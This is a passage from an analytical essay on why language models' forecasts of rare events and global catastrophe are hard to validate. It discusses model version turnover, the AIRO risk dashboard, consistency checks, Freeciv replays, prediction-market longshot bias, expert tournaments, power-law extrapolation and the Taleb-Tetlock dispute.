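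Wind speeds come from 124 stations every day, so the training data contained roughly 2,000 cases above the threshold. Wessel and colleagues did not use much higher thresholds because too few cases exceeded them. A similar penalty for a language model would compare its low forecasts with the number of events among them. If each training step used 100 independent forecasts of 1%, and these were correct, 37% of the steps would contain no event.

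### A new version every two months

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by August researchers were testing a 5.6 version. The version number rose five steps in nine months, or about one every two months. The table compares this pace with the time needed to test forecasts of 1%, using the earlier guess that a live test such as ForecastBench provides 15 useful outcomes a month.

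| True risk behind a 1% forecast | Forecasts for 20 to 1 | Time to collect them | New versions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 5 months | 2 |
| 3% | 230 | 15 months | 7 |
| 2% | 770 | over 4 years | 25 |

If the questions run for a year, six new versions appear before the first deadline passes. Even ordinary accuracy tests lag behind model releases. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 a year after the model's release. A company can avoid the problem by staying with an old version for as long as the developer offers it, but it gives up the improvements in newer ones.

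### What a track record covers

A record of past forecasts applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools and prompts. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 64 live market questions and reported a Brier score of 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it, the latter being worse than always answering 50%. Someone using the same model without search would therefore learn very little from the full system's record.

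A change that helps one model may not help another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had models keep a running summary of the evidence and update their probability after each search. On ForecastBench's scale from 0 to 100, this improved Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0. GPT-5.4 got 0.4 points worse, which could be due to chance. The system also limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so its record can't be used to check a model's 1% forecasts.

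A correction that helps one system may not help another. Platt scaling improved the Brier score of the system in *AIA Forecaster* by about 6%, but it made the score of Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 system 1.7% worse. Both teams used ForecastBench, but with different models and questions, and the scaling parameters a and b may have differed too, so it is unclear why the results differed.

When a weather centre upgrades its model, it can rebuild the forecast record within weeks by running the new version on past dates. A new language model, however, usually has a later knowledge cutoff than its predecessor, so its training data may include the outcomes of the questions used to test the old model. Those questions would then be unusable for testing the new one.

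### How much carries over

Successive versions are likely to make similar errors because they learn from much of the same text, with the same shortage of reports about banks that did not fail. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The correlation should be at least as high between two versions from the same company, and the Polymarket study described earlier did find a higher correlation among Claude models than among all the models it tested.

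But two versions' errors can be highly correlated even when the small probabilities they assign are very different. Suppose one version gives every event in a group a 1% probability and the next gives every event 0.1%. When an event happens, their errors are 0.99 and 0.999, and when it doesn't, they are 0.01 and 0.001. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second version's forecasts are one tenth of the first's.

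Other evidence suggests that calibration in the tail can change a great deal between versions. Wessel and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on the same wind data, varying only the random elements of training. The networks had almost identical overall calibration and CRPS, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated. These networks are much smaller than a language model, and large models may vary less.

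In the study by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models made larger errors on some long-range forecasts of quantities. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive releases of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters on 14 pairs of survey questions. The first two each predicted the direction of the relationship correctly for 13 pairs, and the newest for only 10. This is only weak evidence that calibration can get worse after an update, because the sample was small and the task was not forecasting.

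OpenAI's data on chat failures may be the closest evidence about rare events. From one model to the next, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 types of failure. If errors in forecasts change by similar amounts, a record from the old model is useful but limited, however long it is. An estimate based on k events has a typical relative error of about 1/√k. So if the ratio of true to stated risk typically changes by a factor of 1.5 between versions, the old record is at most as informative as about six events observed with the new version, or about two events if the ratio typically changes by a factor of two.

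### Running old versions on new questions

Nobody seems to have measured this change for small probabilities. Testers cannot safely run new models on old questions, but they could give several successive versions, including old ones, the same open questions. They would use the same tools and prompts for each version and record all the forecasts before any outcome is known. For each version, they would then compare the number of events that occurred among its low forecasts with the number those forecasts implied. Since all versions would forecast the same events, a crisis during the test period would affect all their results, and differences between those results would mostly reflect the models.

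The testers should also fit a correction to one version and apply it unchanged to the next. If the older version's 1% forecasts come true 3% of the time, they should check whether the newer version's do too. Distinguishing 3% from 1% at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 230 independent forecasts on average if the error has persisted, and about 325 if it has disappeared. A second round with different tools would show how much of any change comes from the tools.

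Such a test would take more than a year at 15 outcomes a month, and developers would have to keep the old versions running throughout. It would also need several pairs of versions, because one pair could have similar errors by coincidence. The tested versions would be out of date by the end, but the result would show how much users should rely on an old version's record when a new version appears.

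## Checks that do not wait for outcomes, and forecasts of catastrophe

A model that forecasts a global catastrophe will be out of date long before anyone can compare its forecasts with enough outcomes. Testers therefore rely on substitutes. They can check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, test it in simulated worlds, compare its forecasts with those of markets or experts, and extrapolate from smaller disasters. These checks are much faster, but each can miss a fivefold error in a small probability.

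### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts of catastrophes. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median, the midpoint between the two middle forecasts.

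AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares its forecasts from 10 September with the median answers of an expert panel that the institute surveyed in May and June. The panel answered similar but not identical questions.

| Period | AI-caused: AIRO | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
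| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts differed more than the headline figures suggest. Opus 5's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5%, below the experts' figure, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%.

One reason FRI gives for trusting the forecasts is that an AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July. FRI says only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and it calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people. Models can also answer many more questions than people and update their answers as the news changes, but neither ability shows whether 0.01% is the right number. The ForecastBench result came from a specialised system answering short-term questions, and according to Alexander, general models such as those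 in AIRO are about six months behind such systems.

Outcomes will not show whether AIRO's forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose the true risk of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months is 0.05%, five times AIRO's figure. By the evidence formula, it would take about 7,400 independent years on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the forecast, and three or four catastrophes would occur in that time. There is only one world to observe, and weekly updates add forecasts but no outcomes. The longer horizons hardly help, because reaching the end of 2050 without an AI-caused catastrophe would favour the experts' 2% over AIRO's 6% by only 1.04 to 1.

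### Probabilities that must fit together

In a consistency check, the tester asks a model several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot exceed the chance of one by 2100, and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe cannot exceed the chance of one from any cause.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) mentions the classic penalty for inconsistent probabilities, a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a 6% chance of happening by 2050 but only a 5% chance by 2100, and will bet at those odds. An opponent sells it a bet on 2050 for 6 cents and buys one on 2100 for 5 cents, each paying $1 if the catastrophe happens by that year. The opponent gains $1.01 if the catastrophe happens between the two dates,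 and 1 cent otherwise. Nobody would settle such bets after a real catastrophe, but the example shows that at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

AIRO's figures pass both of these checks. A more demanding one converts them into yearly risks. If the probability is P₁ by one date and P₂ by another date T years later, the average yearly risk in between is

ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)) / T.

For AI-caused catastrophes from 2031 to 2050, this gives ln(0.9953/0.94)/20, or about 0.29% a year. The same calculation for all catastrophes, minus the AI-caused rate, gives a rough rate for other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics.

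| Period | AI-caused, per year | Other causes, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.10% |

The AI column is plausible if the models predict that AI will become dangerous only after the next year or so. The other column is odd because the yearly risk from other causes rises sixfold after the first 12 months and then falls by almost half after 2030. There is no obvious reason for nuclear war or a natural pandemic to follow that timetable. A pandemic that starts next summer might take more than a year to kill a tenth of humanity, which would explain part of the rise. Taking medians can also create such a pattern. The medians rise with the horizon if every model's forecasts do, but medians of separate forecasts need not add up, even when each model is consistent. A tester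 would have to check each model's forecasts to see whether any are inconsistent.

The same kind of check works for thresholds of severity. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) studied Kalshi contracts that pay out if monthly US inflation exceeds 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. Prices should fall as the threshold rises, and the difference between neighbouring prices is the implied probability that inflation lands between the two thresholds. If the contract for more than 0.2% costs 60 cents and the one for more than 0.3% costs 35 cents, the implied chance of landing in between is 25%. If the second contract cost 62 cents, that chance would be −2%, which is impossible. Small violations can occur because some prices are out of date. Angelini sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 100%.

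After this repair the probabilities are always consistent, whether or not they are accurate. To find out whether they contained information about high inflation, Angelini had to compare them with the published figures, using 46 releases of the main consumer price index and 39 of a version that excludes food and energy. The prices helped predict months of high inflation, even when the market's average forecast was close to the economists' consensus. Forecasts of catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because catastrophes happen too rarely to provide a similar series of outcomes.

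AIRO's conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency. FRI asks each model what the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be in six months, and then how the risk would change if progress were faster or slower. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A model's original forecast should be an average over all rates of progress, so a model that raised its forecast for both the faster and slower halves of the possibilities would be inconsistent. If the factor of 1.42 applied to the whole faster half, the factor for the slower half would have to be 0.58.

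Since AIRO repeats its questions every week, testers can also look for predictable changes. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next month should give it now. If nothing happens, the forecast for 2030 should fall gradually towards zero as the deadline approaches. A long, steady rise would suggest that the models are slow to update on information they already have.

None of these checks can detect an error that affects all the forecasts in the same way. If AIRO had published a fifth of each AI-caused figure (0.002%, 0.094%, 1.2% and 2.5%), the probabilities would still rise with the horizon and stay below those for all causes. A model can therefore pass every check while understating the risk fivefold. Consistency checks are still useful for finding careless answers, because a model that fails one has certainly made a mistake somewhere.

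### Worlds that can be replayed

In a simulated world, a tester can find the true probability of an event by repeating the same situation many times. FRI runs its experiments in Freeciv, the strategy game behind ForecastBench-Sim. Alexander explains that researchers can replay a saved game in as many ways as they like to see the whole distribution of outcomes.

Suppose a tester replays a saved game 10,000 times and a certain civilisation collapses in 100 of the replays. The estimated probability of collapse from that position is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If a model read a report on the saved game and gave 0.2%, the tester can tell from that single forecast that it was about five times too low. With ordinary outcomes, which only show whether the event happened, the tester would need about 370 independent forecasts to find the same error. To test a forecast of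 0.01%, the tester would need about a million replays to see the event 100 times, so the method is limited by the available computing power.

Replays can also test forecasts about causes. The tester loads the saved game, changes one thing, such as whether two civilisations sign a treaty, and compares the results with and without the change. This matters for AIRO because it makes conditional forecasts, which language models have been weak at. According to Alexander, when FRI tested conditional questions about a year ago, the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that models had improved but were still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. The factor of 1.42 is therefore less trustworthy than the forecasts it modifies.

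However, a replay shows the true frequency only for the game. Its catastrophes follow rules that programmers wrote, so a kind of disaster they left out never occurs, however many times the tester runs the simulation. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but suggests that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. Likewise, a model that never gives a probability below 1% in a game probably does the same elsewhere, so replays could expose this quickly. But a model that is good at judging how often Freeciv civilisations collapse may still be wrong about pandemics.

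### Contracts under ten cents

A tester can compare a model's forecast with the price of a contract on a prediction market. If the model gives an event a 1% chance and the contract costs 5 cents per dollar of payout, either the forecast or the price is probably wrong. The comparison takes seconds, but market prices are least reliable when they are low.

In betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, measured it on Kalshi, using more than 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. If a 5-cent contract loses 60% after fees, the event happens only about 2% of the time. Comparing forecasts with the market price would then make a model's correct forecast of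 2% look too low and a copy of the price look right. The bias is compatible with the earlier finding that market prices are well calibrated overall, because the difference between 5% and 2% is only three percentage points. There is some evidence that the bias on Kalshi is shrinking.

Testers could try to correct the prices, but the size of the correction depends on how they count. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket and calculated the return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents in three ways:

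- Pooling all the money spent, buyers lost 19.3%, although the 95% interval for this figure includes zero.
- Giving each contract equal weight, they lost 6.3%.
- Grouping related contracts by event and giving each event equal weight, they gained 4.1%.

The sign changes because events with many contracts had worse returns. An election with 50 candidates counts 50 times in the second calculation and once in the third. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency, but in sport cheap contracts made money under the first two methods.

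The probability that corresponds to a price also depends on the time left and the contract's subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the log-odds formula from the previous section to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to go, the slope was 1.73, so prices were too close to 50%. For weather contracts in their last hour, it was 0.69, so prices were too extreme. Using the slopes alone, a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% in the first case and 12% in the second. Le left out all prices below 5 cents, so these slopes may not hold for a contract at 1 cent.

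For catastrophes, markets have further problems. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, which implies a probability a hundred times AIRO's 12-month forecast. Distant deadlines also distort prices. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe by 2050 costs 5 cents and a trader is sure that nothing will happen. Betting against it means tying up 95 cents for 24 years to earn 5 cents, a return of about 0.2% a year. Few people would bother, so the price could stay too high. It could also be too low, because a buyer who expects to be dead if the bet wins has little reason to pay even 1 cent. Comparing a model's forecast with such a price would therefore be a poor test of the forecast.

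### Experts and the 2022 tournament

Experts can give probabilities for events that no market covers. AIRO's estimate of 6% by 2050 is three times the expert panel's 2%, but almost all of the difference comes from their estimates of AI-caused risk. Subtracting that risk from each total leaves 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts, though this comparison is rough because subtracting medians is not exact.

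The models' forecasts may differ from the panel's because they assume faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for different rates of progress up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are slightly above the experts' figures for rapid progress. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow one. AI's share of AIRO's total for 2100 is 65%. Asking the models the same conditional questions as the panel would show whether the forecasts differ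 because of assumptions about how dangerous AI is or about how fast it will progress.

AIRO and the experts could agree and both be wrong. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 study of long-term risks by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and many short-term questions, in four stages designed to encourage accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. FRI found that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had clearly beaten educated members of the public.

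But both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU and QuALITY, which test knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Todd found the same ranking in forecasts from the past 18 months. If a model had made the same error in 2022, comparing its forecasts with either group's would not have revealed it.

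The error also casts doubt on the tournament's estimates of AI risk. Hadshar reported in a post written with FRI that the superforecasters' median for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050. AIRO's figures are now 47 times as high for 2030 and eight times as high for 2050. Forecasters generally expect faster progress to mean more risk, so those who underestimated progress probably gave lower risk estimates than they would have with better information. This is a reason to revise the tournament's estimates upwards, but it does not show by how much.

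Forecasters with equal short-term accuracy can disagree widely about catastrophe. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 superforecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk tried to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than it would be in a random sample. Still, if two kinds of forecaster do equally well on short-term questions and some of them differ about 170-fold on catastrophe, a good short-term record cannot guarantee even a roughly correct estimate of that risk.

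Short-term accuracy therefore shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence and avoid careless overconfidence. A very poor record is a good reason to ignore someone's estimates. Nobody knows whether short-term accuracy predicts accuracy on catastrophes, because no forecaster has a record on catastrophes to compare it with. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, normally accepts the combined forecasts on platforms such as Metaculus but concludes that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk look reliable. The same doubt applies to AIRO.

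### From small disasters to large ones

Small disasters are more common than large ones, so analysts can measure how quickly frequency falls with size and extrapolate to larger disasters. Insurers and engineers do this for floods, and Jones and colleagues used a version of it to predict rare failures of language models.

Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law. If x₀ is a size that analysts have seen often enough to count, the share of those events that exceed a larger size x is

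(x₀/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose that an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people has a 5% chance of starting in any year. A catastrophe in AIRO's sense would kill more than about 800 million, or 8,000 times as many. The forecast then depends on α:

| Tail index α | Share of epidemics that become catastrophes | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
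| 0.3 | 6.7% | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.009% |

The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 epidemics and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. The yearly chance of a catastrophe varies 36-fold across that interval. At one epidemic every 20 years, a record of 25 covers five centuries, during which medicine, travel and population size have changed greatly.

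AI-related disasters offer even less to extrapolate from. The experts in FRI's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, they thought it as likely as not to happen by 2035. Forecasts of these events will be testable much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. But a catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold, which is much too far to extrapolate any fitted curve.

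AIRO also forecasts intermediate events, including human-caused epidemics and cyberattacks. These forecasts could be compared with experts' forecasts, but the thresholds differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. AIRO's threshold is 100,000 deaths too, but it also counts events that cause an equivalent amount of illness or $220 billion in economic damage. AIRO's probability for the same period should therefore be higher, even if the models and the experts agree completely.

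Extrapolation also fails if large disasters have different causes from small ones. The experts mostly expected the first major AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might instead involve an engineered virus or a system that escaped human control. The number of power cuts and hospital failures caused by AI would then be a poor guide to the risk of such a catastrophe, just as training on weak cyclones did not enable the weather model FourCastNet to forecast Category 5 storms.

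### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that a probability of this kind would be of little use even if it were right. In the 2020 paper, Taleb distinguishes the probability that losses exceed a threshold from the expected loss beyond it. For a power law with α above 1, the expected loss from events above a threshold K is

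p × K × α/(α − 1),

where p is the probability of exceeding K. If there is a 1% chance of losing more than €1 billion, multiplying the two gives €10 million. With α = 3 the correct figure is €15 million, and with α = 1.15 it is €77 million. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. A forecaster who correctly says 1% has therefore provided only part of what an insurer needs.

Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not imply good decisions, and may even be a sign of bad ones. For example, a trader who believes that a share price has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10% can sensibly bet against it, even though it will probably rise, because the expected change is −2.3%.

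The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and his co-authors Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in the 2022 paper *False dichotomy alert*. By their opponents' account, they denied that one must choose between probabilities for yes-or-no questions and full distributions. They argued that probabilities from tournaments can provide information about tail risks, and they challenged Taleb to publish the results of his own strategies for hedging against them.

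Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the challenge because a single track record proves little, especially when it can hide tail risks. They also objected that words such as "war" do not define an event, since a war can have 200 casualties or a million, and that small errors in a probability can correspond to large errors in the size of an event. Under a power law, the size that has probability p of being exceeded is proportional to p^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, halving the probability makes the corresponding size four times as large. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. They show that if the probability is uncertain and could be close to zero, the average of the corresponding size can be infinite. They also doubt that better probabilities change decisions, and ask what difference it would make to revise the chance of a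 conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

AIRO avoids some of these problems. It defines a catastrophe by a number of deaths, which leaves little doubt about which events count. For events that kill at least 10% of humanity, the expected number of deaths is also at most ten times the probability multiplied by the threshold, because no event can kill more than 100%. The expected harm could still exceed that product by much more for someone who considers extinction far worse than the sum of the deaths. At lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths, Taleb's objection applies in full.

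Forecasters can also ask about several thresholds, as AIRO does, to build a rough distribution. Taleb objects that reproducing an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. A few thresholds may be enough for many practical purposes, but the shape of the tail above the highest one remains unknown.

The example of 15% and 17% is convincing about decisions but hardly typical. The 2022 superforecasters' and AIRO's estimates of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 differ eightfold, and a government would have good reason to spend very different amounts on prevention depending on which it knew to be right. Taleb's stronger argument is that a tournament cannot establish which is right. His alternative, studying the shape of the distribution, has the same weakness. It can show that a pandemic could be far larger than any so far, which is a good argument for precaution,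 but the same kind of analysis produced the 36-fold range in the epidemic example. Neither approach can validate a small probability of catastrophe within a useful time.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A very small probability usually rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a risk of one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

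P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

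A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular problem, and an error of calculation. Even calculation errors are common. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and roughly 11% of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers contained errors.

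When the estimate is one in a billion, doubt about the argument pushes the probability up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than stated.

The effect on AIRO's forecasts depends on their size. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models' analysis of the danger is wrong and that, if so, the risk within 12 months is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, six times the published 0.01%. For 2050, the same 5% chance, with a risk of 10% if the analysis is wrong, would raise the forecast only from 6% to 6.2%. These inputs are invented, and the published 0.01% may already allow for errors in the models' reasoning. If it does not, the 12-month figure is the most likely to be several times too low and the hardest to test with outcomes.

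Ord and colleagues suggest looking for a second, independent argument, because two unrelated arguments are unlikely to both be wrong. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, and language models tend to share errors anyway, so the four provide less protection than four independent models would. A physical or biological analysis of a specific route to catastrophe would be a more independent check, though it would cover only that route.
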